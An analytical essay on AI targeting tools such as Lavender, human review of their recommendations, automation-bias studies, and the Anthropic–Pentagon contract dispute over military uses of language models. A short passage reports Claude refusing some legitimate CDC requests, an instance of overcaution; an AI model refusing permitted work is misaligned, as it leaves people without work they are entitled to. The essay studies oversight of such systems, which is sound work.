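The Israeli military used two targeting programs in Gaza, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) for buildings and Lavender for people. The Conversation cites an earlier press report that the Gospel generates targets "almost automatically", and that a former intelligence officer called it "a mass assassination factory". The main account of Lavender is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war.

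The officers said that in earlier wars the army attacked people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. The list had a few dozen names, and an officer cross-checked the evidence on each. After the Hamas-led attack of October 7, 2023, which killed about 1,200 people, the army decided to target every member of Hamas' military wing, whatever their rank. It had never routinely tracked junior members. Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how closely they resembled known militants, and at its peak it flagged about 37,000 people.

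For about the first two weeks, Lavender was only an auxiliary tool. Intelligence staff then checked a random sample of several hundred of its targets by hand and found that it was right about their links to Hamas 90 percent of the time. After that, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the software had selected someone, a change in policy that didn't require altering the software.

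An officer whom the magazine calls B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked dozens a day. He only made sure that the target was a man, often by listening to a voice, because Hamas has no women in its military wing. He said he contributed nothing as a human "apart from being a stamp of approval". A separate check estimated how many civilians the strike would kill. Two of the officers said that in the first weeks the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. Another program, Where's Daddy?, alerted operators when a target had entered his family's home. According to the investigation's sources, the army had stopped mass-producing junior targets by the time of publication, partly because of American pressure.

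Checking a sample before trusting the lists was sensible, but the result applied only to the settings in use that day. If the sample contained 300 names, the true error rate under those settings was probably between 7 and 13 percent. B. said that when targets ran short, officers lowered the rating needed for an attack, while their superiors shouted "Bring us more targets". At times they also defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and the software began to flag police and civil defence workers. The officers mentioned no new sample after these changes. Checking the target's sex also could not catch what B. described as the most common mistake, in which a militant had given his phone to a son, brother or other man.

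### The denial, and what is known since

The Israeli military (IDF) rejected this account in a statement to the Guardian. It said that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict who is one, and that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Fortune (2024) noted that the investigation's sources were all unnamed and that Fortune could not verify their claims.

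Some of the evidence against the claim that no such system exists comes from the military itself. Human Rights Watch (2024) cites a February 2023 presentation in which the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that the unit had first used in Gaza in 2021. The organisation believes that this was Lavender or something built on the same technology. According to +972 Magazine, which obtained a recording, the same officer also stressed that people make the final decisions. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military has a tool that does what Where's Daddy? reportedly does, but could not document when or where the military had used any of these programs.

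The 20-second check is less certain. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin's *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) calls early reports that operators had only seconds to decide "likely incorrect". Citing later press coverage, it attributes what happened to the level of confidence that commanders chose to accept. In a later investigation carried by NZ Herald and based on more than a dozen interviews, people familiar with the military's practices said it had greatly expanded the number of civilian deaths it would accept. Some thought automation had made this possible by producing targets so easily. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* suggests that if checks did last under a minute, the likely reason was a mixture of automation bias, pressure for quantity and tired analysts.

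These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because an army's directives can require an independent examination while its officers accept a voice on the phone as one. Commanders who set a threshold and accept a 10 percent error rate have made a decision, and +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* makes this point in its title. But that single decision covered thousands of people, and by B.'s account nobody then made a decision about each person. Time-stamped logs of who opened which file, and for how long, could settle whether anyone did, but none are public.

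### The arithmetic of fast review

The United States struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran. One reviewer working nonstop for those 24 hours would have about 86 seconds per target, and ten teams splitting the targets would have just over 14 minutes per target. The actual time may be longer, because planners can review many targets before a war starts. At 20 seconds a check, one person could approve 1,440 targets in an eight-hour shift, or 4,320 in 24 hours.

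B. checked far fewer than that. Sixty checks of 20 seconds take 20 minutes, and over a full shift he could have given each target eight minutes. Unless other duties filled his day, he had time for longer checks and was quick because the rule required so little. Checking all 37,000 people for 15 minutes each would have taken 9,250 hours. Fifty analysts could have done this in a little over three weeks, though it would have been a burden in wartime.

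The value of a check depends on how many mistakes it catches. The table assumes that 10 percent of the flagged people were flagged by mistake and that reviewers never reject a correct target.

| Share of errors caught | Wrong targets approved, out of 1,000 flagged | Errors among approved targets | Wrong targets approved, out of 37,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10% | 3,700 |
| 25% | 75 | 7.7% | 2,775 |
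| 50% | 50 | 5.3% | 1,850 |
| 80% | 20 | 2.2% | 740 |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | 185 |

Checking only the target's sex would catch half the errors if half of the wrongly flagged people were women, but far fewer if most errors came from phones passed between men. The last column counts people left on the list by mistake. The number of deaths could be lower, because the army did not attack everyone on the list, or higher, because a strike on the wrong person can also kill bystanders.

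### Experiments on automation bias

The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice despite good reason to trust it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, looked for both among 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

Participants judged from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with only part of the aircraft visible and 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In most of these rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

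Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent among people with the least background in AI, 25 percent among those with somewhat more, and 16 percent among those with the most. If officers follow the same pattern, a short introductory course could lead them to trust AI advice more at first. But the researchers did not train anyone, so other differences between the groups may explain the result.

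Changing an answer is also sensible when the advice is right, and these participants needed help. They averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than guessing.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, and compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The cadets changed their answers about 60 percent as often. The rates are 14 and 23 percent in the paper's summary tables, but 6.5 and 11.6 percent in its main comparison. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide, the young civilians followed the AI's wrong advice in 9 percent of 1,592 trials. That total seems to include trials in which the AI was right, so the rate for trials in which it was wrong is probably about twice as high.

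The researchers conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias and think the cadets' training may be the reason. Skill could also explain the difference, since people who are good at a task have less reason to change their answers. The cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 percent for the civilians. In addition, the civilians took part three years before the cadets, when fewer people had used AI.

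The most useful result for checking upgrades is that cadets changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5 percent of rounds) than when it was described as still in testing (4.6 percent). Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference. The "tested" advisers were right no more often than the others, so the description did not justify the extra trust, which the paper treats as well judged. After an upgrade, officers could similarly trust a system because of tests that an earlier version passed when it had a different job.

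### What the laboratory leaves out

In these experiments, nobody dies, no commander demands more targets, and participants make only ten decisions, whereas an officer may be making the thousandth of a long night. The aircraft also has a correct identity that a person can check in seconds, while even the officers who used Lavender disagreed about who counted as a member of Hamas.

Two features of the experiment's design matter even more. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer with a list of targets sees the software's answer first and may never form an opinion to compare it with. The advice was also wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varies. A program that is right 90 percent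 of the time may therefore get less scrutiny than the advisers in the experiment.

Most of these differences suggest that the bias would be worse in war. But an officer who may kill someone has a stronger reason to be careful than a cadet earning a bonus of 0.1 percent of a course grade. Only measuring the real system with its real users can show which effect is stronger.

### Five measurements

| Measurement | What to record | Warning sign | How it can mislead |
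|---|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | When the recommendation appears and when the approver answers | Approvals faster than a skilled analyst can read the evidence | A screen left open over lunch looks like careful thought |
| Rate of rejection | Rejections by person, shift and type of target | A rate far below the software's known error rate | The approver may be rejecting the wrong ones |
| Access to evidence | Whether approvers can open the original video or intercept, and how often they do | Approvals with nothing opened | Opening a file is not the same as reading it |
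| Power to refuse | What happens to refused targets and to the people who refuse them | Staff pass a refused target around until someone approves it | People who fear a penalty may never refuse, which leaves nothing to record |
| Planted errors | How many known mistakes the approver catches | A low catch rate | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |

Reports should give the time taken for each decision, not only the average. If thirty approvals take 10 seconds each and one takes 10 minutes, the average is 29 seconds, which is not close to any of the actual times.

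The rejection rate means little without an independent estimate of the software's error rate. To get that estimate, people should thoroughly check a sample of recommendations and repeat the check after every change of settings. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, the chance that 30 in a row are all correct is about 4 percent. An approver who accepts 30 in a row may have happened to receive 30 correct ones, but the files are worth checking. Commanders should not set a quota for rejections, because approvers would meet it by rejecting targets at random.

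The power to refuse is the hardest to measure, and interviews by someone outside the chain of command will probably reveal more about it than the logs. The interviewer can ask whether refusing a target requires a written explanation while approving one takes only a click, and whether anyone counts how many targets are approved each day. B.'s account of superiors shouting for targets would be a serious warning even if every log looked normal.

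The most direct test is to plant recommendations known to be wrong without telling the approver which ones they are. Airports test X-ray screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to scans of real bags. In a targeting system, the tester needs a technical block to ensure that an approved fake can never reach a weapon, and exercises are the safest place to start.

Twenty planted errors are enough for a rough result. If approvers must catch 16 to pass, one who catches 90 percent of errors would pass about 96 times in 100, and one who catches half would pass less than 1 time in 100. The planted errors should resemble those the system makes, such as targeting a militant's old phone that his brother now uses, or a former barracks that is now a school. They should also be rare, because people who expect planted errors look harder. If one recommendation in a hundred contains a planted error,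 the test needs 2,000 recommendations, so it may have to cover a whole team over several weeks.

The tester should also include some correct recommendations that look odd. Otherwise an approver could get a perfect score by refusing everything unusual. For a small share of cases, it is worth asking analysts for their own judgement before they see the software's, as the experiments did.

### Mistakes without a machine

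People also make fatal mistakes without a machine's advice, and sometimes by rejecting it. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew overruled it under extreme stress. B. himself trusted Lavender more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago".

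This is a good argument against assuming that more human involvement always makes targeting safer, and a reason to test people and software on the same cases. An owner could give past cases whose facts are now known to analysts alone, to the software alone, and to both together. If analysts and software together do no better than the software alone, the approval step adds only delay. The owner should then either improve the step or openly admit that the software decides.

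A lower error rate doesn't necessarily make software safer than manual analysis, because software also lets an army target more people. Suppose analysts working by hand produce 50 targets and are wrong about 20 percent of the time, which means ten mistaken targets. Software that is wrong half as often but flags 37,000 people produces 3,700 mistakes. Using the software could kill many more people by mistake, because the army could attack people whom nobody would have had time to investigate by hand.

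### Three proposals

*AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposes that the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to software that recommends targets. A named person would be accountable for each attack, operators would have to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage, and the system would keep logs and readable records of its reasoning. Lawyers would review the software as a means or method of warfare.

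This would close the gap that left Maven's move into targeting outside the directive. The logs are the most valuable part, because four of the five measurements depend on such records. The demand for careful review is weaker, since B. could have signed a form saying he had reviewed each target. Written reasoning helps only if it reflects how the software reached its answer, so the memo calls for reasoning records that are "faithful" as well as readable.

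The staffing looks manageable. Reviewing each of 1,000 targets a day three times, for 15 minutes each time, would take 750 hours, or about 94 people working eight-hour shifts. That is several times the 20 or so people who ran the 18th Airborne Corps' exercises with Maven, but a small fraction of the 2,000 who did similar work in 2003.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and it would not apply to defences that have to react instantly. ARI argues that people need about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation and keep improving it until about seven seconds. Part of the evidence is a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, whose task of viewing a road differs from reviewing a file of intercepted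 calls.

ARI calls five seconds a bare minimum, but its own history of the Patriot air-defence system suggests even this is too low. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a Tornado, an allied jet, after its operator had less than ten seconds to react. ARI concludes that an operator with ten seconds or less cannot take in a recommendation and override it. The Army then kept launchers on standby so that firing would require a deliberate human step. In a second accident, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", apparently without realising that the system would then fire automatically. More time would not have helped someone who didn't know he was giving approval, so a tester should also ask operators what each command does.

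The rule would make little difference to decision-support software because it covers autonomous attacks. Even if Congress extended it to such software, a 20-second check would be four times as long as the five-second minimum. At five seconds each, one person could approve 17,280 targets in 24 hours. An approver can also wait for the timer to run out without checking anything. A better test for software like Lavender would be to time skilled analysts on real files and investigate approvals that are much faster. The proposal's main strength is that a commander who wanted to remove the human decision would have to justify it to Congress.

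Blanchard and Bruun, writing for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, compare how rules might treat autonomous weapons and decision-support software. Most safeguards for the weapons either apply before launch, such as limits on the area, duration and types of target, or let a supervisor stop the attack. Safeguards for the software have to protect the user's ability to question, correct or ignore its output. Governments could add the software to the existing UN talks on autonomous weapons, start separate talks, or give it no special treatment. Adding it to the existing talks would draw on a decade of expertise but might cover only the software closest to a weapon. Separate talks could cover more, but would take longer and might produce rules that contradict those for weapons. Blanchard and Bruun recommend that governments consider separate talks and use what they have learned from the existing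 ones.

A government can test its own approvals without waiting for either set of talks. The same software can fall under either set of rules depending on how people use it, and the five measurements can show which set applies. If approvers miss most planted errors, the owner should treat the system as one that selects its own targets, at step 6, and require the review such a weapon would need. The measurements would also help define "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the Senate's draft defence act would require but does not define.

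## Limiting the uses of general AI models by policy and contract

A user can put a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to a new use just by typing a new request. A staff officer can use it to draft a leave form in the morning and rank possible targets in the afternoon. Triggers tied to equipment and software versions won't detect this change in use. The limits on such models are mostly written into the rules a company publishes for all its customers and its contracts with particular customers.

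Companies have loosened both their policy and contract limits since 2024. In early 2026 one supplier, Anthropic, refused to give up its last two limits on military use. The lawsuits that followed made emails, contract terms and sworn statements public. These records are the best evidence available on whether a supplier's contract can serve as a checkpoint.

### Three public policies

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The company then replaced these bans with a rule against harming people, which prohibited users from acting to "develop or use weapons" but did not mention the military. OpenAI said it wanted to allow national security work such as the cybersecurity tools it was building with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

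Meta publishes its Llama models as open weights, so anyone can download them and run them on their own computers. Its policy for Llama bans "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications". In November 2024 Meta made an exception for US agencies working on defence and for contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir.

As it left Project Maven in 2018, Google promised not to build "weapons or other technologies whose principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people. In February 2025, it deleted its whole list of things it would not build. In its new principles, Google promises "appropriate human oversight" and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

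OpenAI had good reason to rewrite its blanket ban on military use, which did not distinguish a military hospital's appointment system from a missile. But none of the new policies distinguishes between summarising a report and proposing a target, and a user could argue that software which only recommends a strike does not "use" a weapon. The new rules are also harder for outsiders to check, because showing that an army uses ChatGPT is no longer enough to establish a breach. A journalist would also have to find out what the army uses it for.

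### From the office to operations

In June 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI an agreement worth up to $200 million for prototypes in both "warfighting and enterprise domains", where "enterprise" means office work. In July it gave agreements with the same ceiling to Anthropic, Google and xAI, which makes Grok. Because OpenAI's agreement covers both kinds of work, an auditor who used it as a baseline could not tell from it alone whether a model had moved from office work to warfighting.

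US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 they could access a version called Claude Gov through other companies' platforms. Anthropic wrote a separate usage policy for the Pentagon's work, with fewer restrictions than its commercial one. By January 2026 this written policy allowed Claude to be used beyond office work, for the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations.

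On January 3, 2026, US forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid on Caracas. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that they had used Claude through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. Claude's role in the raid is not publicly known. It might have summarised documents or helped to plan the attack, which are different steps on the role scale.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, stated in court papers that an Anthropic executive, talking to one of the Pentagon's software suppliers, had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Press reports linked this conversation to Palantir and the Venezuela raid. The California district court found nothing in the Pentagon's file to show what had worried the executive, and Michael identified no attempt by Anthropic to stop Claude's use in the operation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive,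 told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

When the United States began striking Iran at the end of February, Claude reportedly still ran the language functions of the Maven Smart System. The Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. That would put Claude at step 3 (recommend) inside a system that had reached step 4. There are no public figures on how many targets Claude proposed, how many of its proposals officers rejected, or how often it was wrong.

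### The limits Anthropic kept

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial models. The Pentagon told the company to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans.

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, the blogger thezvi calls this "highly unusual language" and notes that Anthropic was willing either to continue under its existing contract or to let the Pentagon end it. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

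Anthropic's weapons limit applied only to step 6 of the role scale, fully autonomous weapons. It would not have stopped Claude from ranking targets in Iran, which is an earlier step, or required anyone to tell Anthropic that Claude had started doing so. A supplier that wants to prevent drift towards autonomous weapons needs to know when its model first recommends a target, several steps before the use it forbids.

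The company also had no way to enforce either limit. It could not see what military users asked Claude or how they used the answers. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each request, but Anthropic had no access to the scores, and the scoring could not block anything.

### The deadline and the designation

Amodei met Hegseth on February 24. By an account the government did not dispute in court, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He also said the Pentagon had other suppliers, who would never hold "any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The court later pointed out that he was threatening to treat Anthropic either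 as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. The formal letter, which reached Anthropic on March 4, was much narrower. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it applied only to customers' use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the Department of War, the name the Pentagon now uses.

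Also on March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here". Two days earlier, he had signed the memo that justified the designation by calling Anthropic hostile.

The designation greatly increased what Anthropic could lose by refusing. Before February 27, it stood to lose an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Afterwards, it told the court that it might lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if the measures stood. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with doubts about working with it, and trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment. Any supplier considering its own limits now has to take the risk of such losses into account.

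### Two courts, two laws

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which it did on March 9. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on March 26 and ruled against most of them on August 27. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused on April 8 to suspend the other designation, in an order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The Pentagon reviewed that designation and reaffirmed it in June, according to Miller's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (2026). The appeals court upheld it two to one on September 25 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

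| Question | California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk, under the law at issue? | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Was there evidence of a risk? | Very little: a four-page memo, and no way for Anthropic to reach a deployed model | Enough: limits trained into Claude, past refusals, and doubt over one operation |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
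| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No, the penalties came first | Yes, promptly afterwards |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

The courts disagreed partly because the laws are worded differently. An American company with a contract dispute fits more easily under "any person" than under "an adversary". But the courts also interpreted the same events differently, most obviously on whether the government was punishing speech.

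The appeals court's reasoning on risk is hard to limit to Anthropic. The majority relied on Anthropic training Claude to refuse some tasks, but other suppliers also train their models to refuse some things, and OpenAI has said publicly that it does not give the Pentagon models without safety training. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That description applies to every large language model, including those that replaced Claude in Maven. In California, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its rivals and relied instead on its distrust of Anthropic.

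In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading of the law, when Congress's discussion of the law pointed to different threats. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fits the law's definition of a supply chain risk.

On October 13, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not ruled on the request by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant it. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed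 rulings that favoured the executive.

Neither court has questioned the Pentagon's right to choose its suppliers. Judge Lin wrote that it was "undisputedly free" to do so, and her March order let it switch to other models. A supplier can refuse to sell for a given use, but it can't make the Pentagon accept that limit, because the Pentagon can buy from another supplier.

### The argument over a veto

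The government's main argument is that elected officials should decide how the military uses AI, because voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can replace a company's chief executive. A commander who plans an operation around a tool also needs to know that it will work during the operation. Thayer (2026), who also filed a brief for the government, writes in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates "operational uncertainty" when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

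Michael's evidence for this was a meeting on December 4, 2025. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. If that is accurate, it was a poor arrangement, because an officer under attack should not have to call a company for permission, and a company official who knows nothing about the battle is badly placed to decide.

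The government's fear of sabotage is less convincing. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a war. But a deployed model is a fixed file that Anthropic cannot reach, and the government later retreated from its claim that the company had a back door. It argued instead that Anthropic might secretly build its moral views into the next model, which Lawfare describes as a concern about undisclosed guardrails. Cloud companies and the Pentagon test each new version before anyone uses it in operations. These tests can miss things, but that is equally true for a model from a supplier that has accepted every term.

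In the best-documented refusal, in 2025, Claude declined some requests from a civilian agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. The incident shows that a general model's built-in limits can obstruct legitimate government work, which is a good reason to test a model on the actual job before relying on it.

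Anthropic's case had two parts. On weapons, it argued that Claude was not reliable enough. Anthropic wrote in its February 26 statement that fully autonomous weapons need "proper guardrails, which don't exist today". This is a claim about the product, of the kind manufacturers routinely make. A company that states how much weight its rope will hold is not accused of seeking a veto over how customers use it. The argument implies that the limit should end once the models are reliable enough, so it would have been stronger if Anthropic had named a test of that reliability.

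Amodei argued that AI makes forms of surveillance possible "that existing law was not written to address". For example, US agencies can buy location records from data brokers without a warrant. Analysts could never read the records of millions of people, but a model could combine them to show who meets whom. An "any lawful use" clause allows any use that Congress has not yet prohibited.

This second argument gained support on March 2, three days after Hegseth announced the designation, when OpenAI published an addition to its own Pentagon contract. The addition bars deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sellers. By agreeing to it, the Pentagon accepted that a contract could usefully address the point.

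The government is right that a company should not approve operations one at a time. A contract can still set limits, because a commander can plan around limits agreed in advance. The government's argument also doesn't justify the penalties, since the Pentagon could have let the contract lapse.

### What the rivals agreed to

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified networks on February 27, the day of the designation. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes the main terms, which let the Pentagon use the models "for all lawful purposes". OpenAI also lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI says the contract has more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified use, including Anthropic's.

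The clause on weapons is weaker than the red line because it bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop, so the clause forbids nothing unless another rule requires human control.

OpenAI says that later changes in law or policy will not loosen the contract, because it refers to the rules as they stand today. The published wording gives the directive's date, January 25, 2023, in a sentence about testing, but the sentence about human control refers to policy in general. If the Pentagon changes its policy, the two sides could reasonably disagree about which version applies.

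OpenAI relies more on how it delivers the models. They run only in the cloud, and the company argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. Cloud-only delivery is an obstacle for a drone that has lost its link to jamming, but much less of one for headquarters software that picks targets and sends orders to drones that are still connected. OpenAI also runs its own filters, which it can update, and has staff with security clearances working alongside the users.

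OpenAI therefore has more practical control than Anthropic had, even though Hegseth had objected to suppliers having a veto. The Pentagon may have cared most about the words "all lawful purposes", or may have trusted OpenAI more.

One of OpenAI's terms is a good model for other contracts. The Pentagon confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service, and that serving them would require a new agreement. Both sides can tell when a new agency asks for access, without first having to agree on what counts as surveillance.

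The terms that other suppliers accepted are less clear. The press reported in February 2026 that xAI had agreed to all lawful uses on classified systems. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon's other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Nevertheless, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacity to support Anthropic.

### The power to end contracts

The White House made part of the Pentagon's position general policy in its memorandum of June 5, 2026. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that the forces depend on. They must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies.

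This covers subcontractors, including a company that sells its model only through Palantir. Agencies can end a contract for default, which treats the supplier as having broken it, or for convenience, which requires no fault. The memorandum does not define a "pattern of conduct". The word "repeatedly" suggests that one refusal during negotiations would not count as one, but a cautious supplier may not want to risk even a single refusal.

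The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the principles in the national security memorandum on AI to become contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026). These principles include respect for civil liberties and a ban on unlawful surveillance. A statement by the privacy group EPIC says the memorandum pays only "lip service" to civil liberties (*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI*, 2026).

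OpenAI's contract may conflict with the new policy because a supplier that runs and updates its own filters can prevent some uses of its model. The memorandum lets companies modify a system with the government's approval, but it is unclear whether this exception also lets them prevent uses. If it does, a filter that the Pentagon has approved is acceptable; otherwise, any filter that the supplier controls is a problem. A company negotiating a contract should have the Pentagon approve its filters in writing.

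The memorandum also tells agencies to bring in models from several suppliers. That protects the forces if one supplier fails, but it means that one company's refusal will rarely prevent a use. Maven's users moved from Claude to ChatGPT and Grok, to which Anthropic's two limits did not apply.

### What a workable clause needs

A contract clause can still catch a change of role if it leaves the decision to a public official. Suppose the army in the border tower example buys a language model to summarise the tower's daily logs. The clause might read:

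"The Army may use the model to summarise logs and draft reports. Before anyone uses it to rank or propose people, vehicles or places for attack, or connects it to a system that does, the brigade must notify the supplier and the Army's reviewing official in writing. The official decides whether the new use may begin. In an emergency the brigade may begin first and give notice within 72 hours. An inspector with the necessary clearance may examine the model's logs at any time. If the inspector finds a new use that the official has not approved, the brigade must suspend that use until the official decides, and the official must report it to the secretary of the Army."

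The clause contains a defined use, a named trigger, notice of the changed use, a right to audit, and a consequence. The supplier learns of the change and can say that the model isn't fit for the job, but it can't stop an operation, which answers the government's complaint about vetoes. If the model later makes the mistake the supplier predicted, the supplier's warning is on file. The supplier can also decline to renew the contract.

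The clause is weaker than Anthropic wanted because the official may approve an autonomous weapon. A company that considers a use unacceptable no matter who approves it still needs a flat prohibition, and has to accept that the Pentagon may buy from another company. A company worried mainly about reliability could accept the weaker clause.

Three common arrangements make such clauses harder to apply: classified networks, resale through another company, and open-weight models.

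| Part of the clause | Classified network | Resale through an integrator | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined use | Works if it names a role and not a mission | Must appear in both contracts | A licence can state it, but users can ignore it |
| Named trigger | Only insiders can see it happen | The integrator is best placed to see it | Works only as the user's own rule |
| Notice | Needs cleared recipients | Must pass through the integrator | The supplier may not know the user exists |
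| Right to audit | Needs a cleared inspector | Must cover the integrator's logs | Works only if the user keeps logs |
| Consequence | An official can suspend the use | The integrator can swap the model and escape the clause | The supplier can sue, if it finds out |

### Classified networks

A contract can define how a model may be used without revealing much to an enemy, because it doesn't have to mention a country, a target or an operation. For example, it can allow "summarising and translating" and require notice before "recommending targets". The notice can be just as brief, because the supplier needs to know that the model's role has changed but not where.

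Audits are harder. Anthropic couldn't see what users asked its model, even though it had a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Records existed, at least in the form of Claude Gov's risk scores, but nobody had both the right to read them and a reason to check whether the model's role had changed. A government inspector from outside the project could make that check without revealing any secrets to the supplier.

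OpenAI says its filters let it check independently that nobody crosses its red lines. A filter can detect a request to rank vehicles by threat, but it can't easily detect whether the user will send a patrol to look at the top-ranked vehicle or a missile to destroy it, because that happens after the model has answered. An inspector would need to compare the model's logs with the orders that followed.

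### Resale through integrators

An integrator is a company that builds other firms' products into a larger system, as Palantir did with Claude in Maven. The model's supplier then has a contract with the integrator, and the integrator has one with the Pentagon. A limit in the supplier's contract doesn't bind the Pentagon unless the integrator's contract with the Pentagon repeats it. Michael's memo relied on the terms of the Pentagon's prime contractor when it called the use Anthropic had questioned "clearly permitted".

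The same incident shows why a supplier needs an explicit contractual right to be told about new uses. An Anthropic executive asked a partner how the military was using Claude, and a government memo cited the question as evidence of hostility. If the contracts had required the partner to report new uses, the executive would not have had to ask.

Integrators also let users build their own tools, so a named trigger has to cover those tools as well as what the integrator delivers. In Maven, Palantir's software could in principle record when a user creates an assistant that ranks targets and send that record to the reviewing official, so no one would have to remember to report it.

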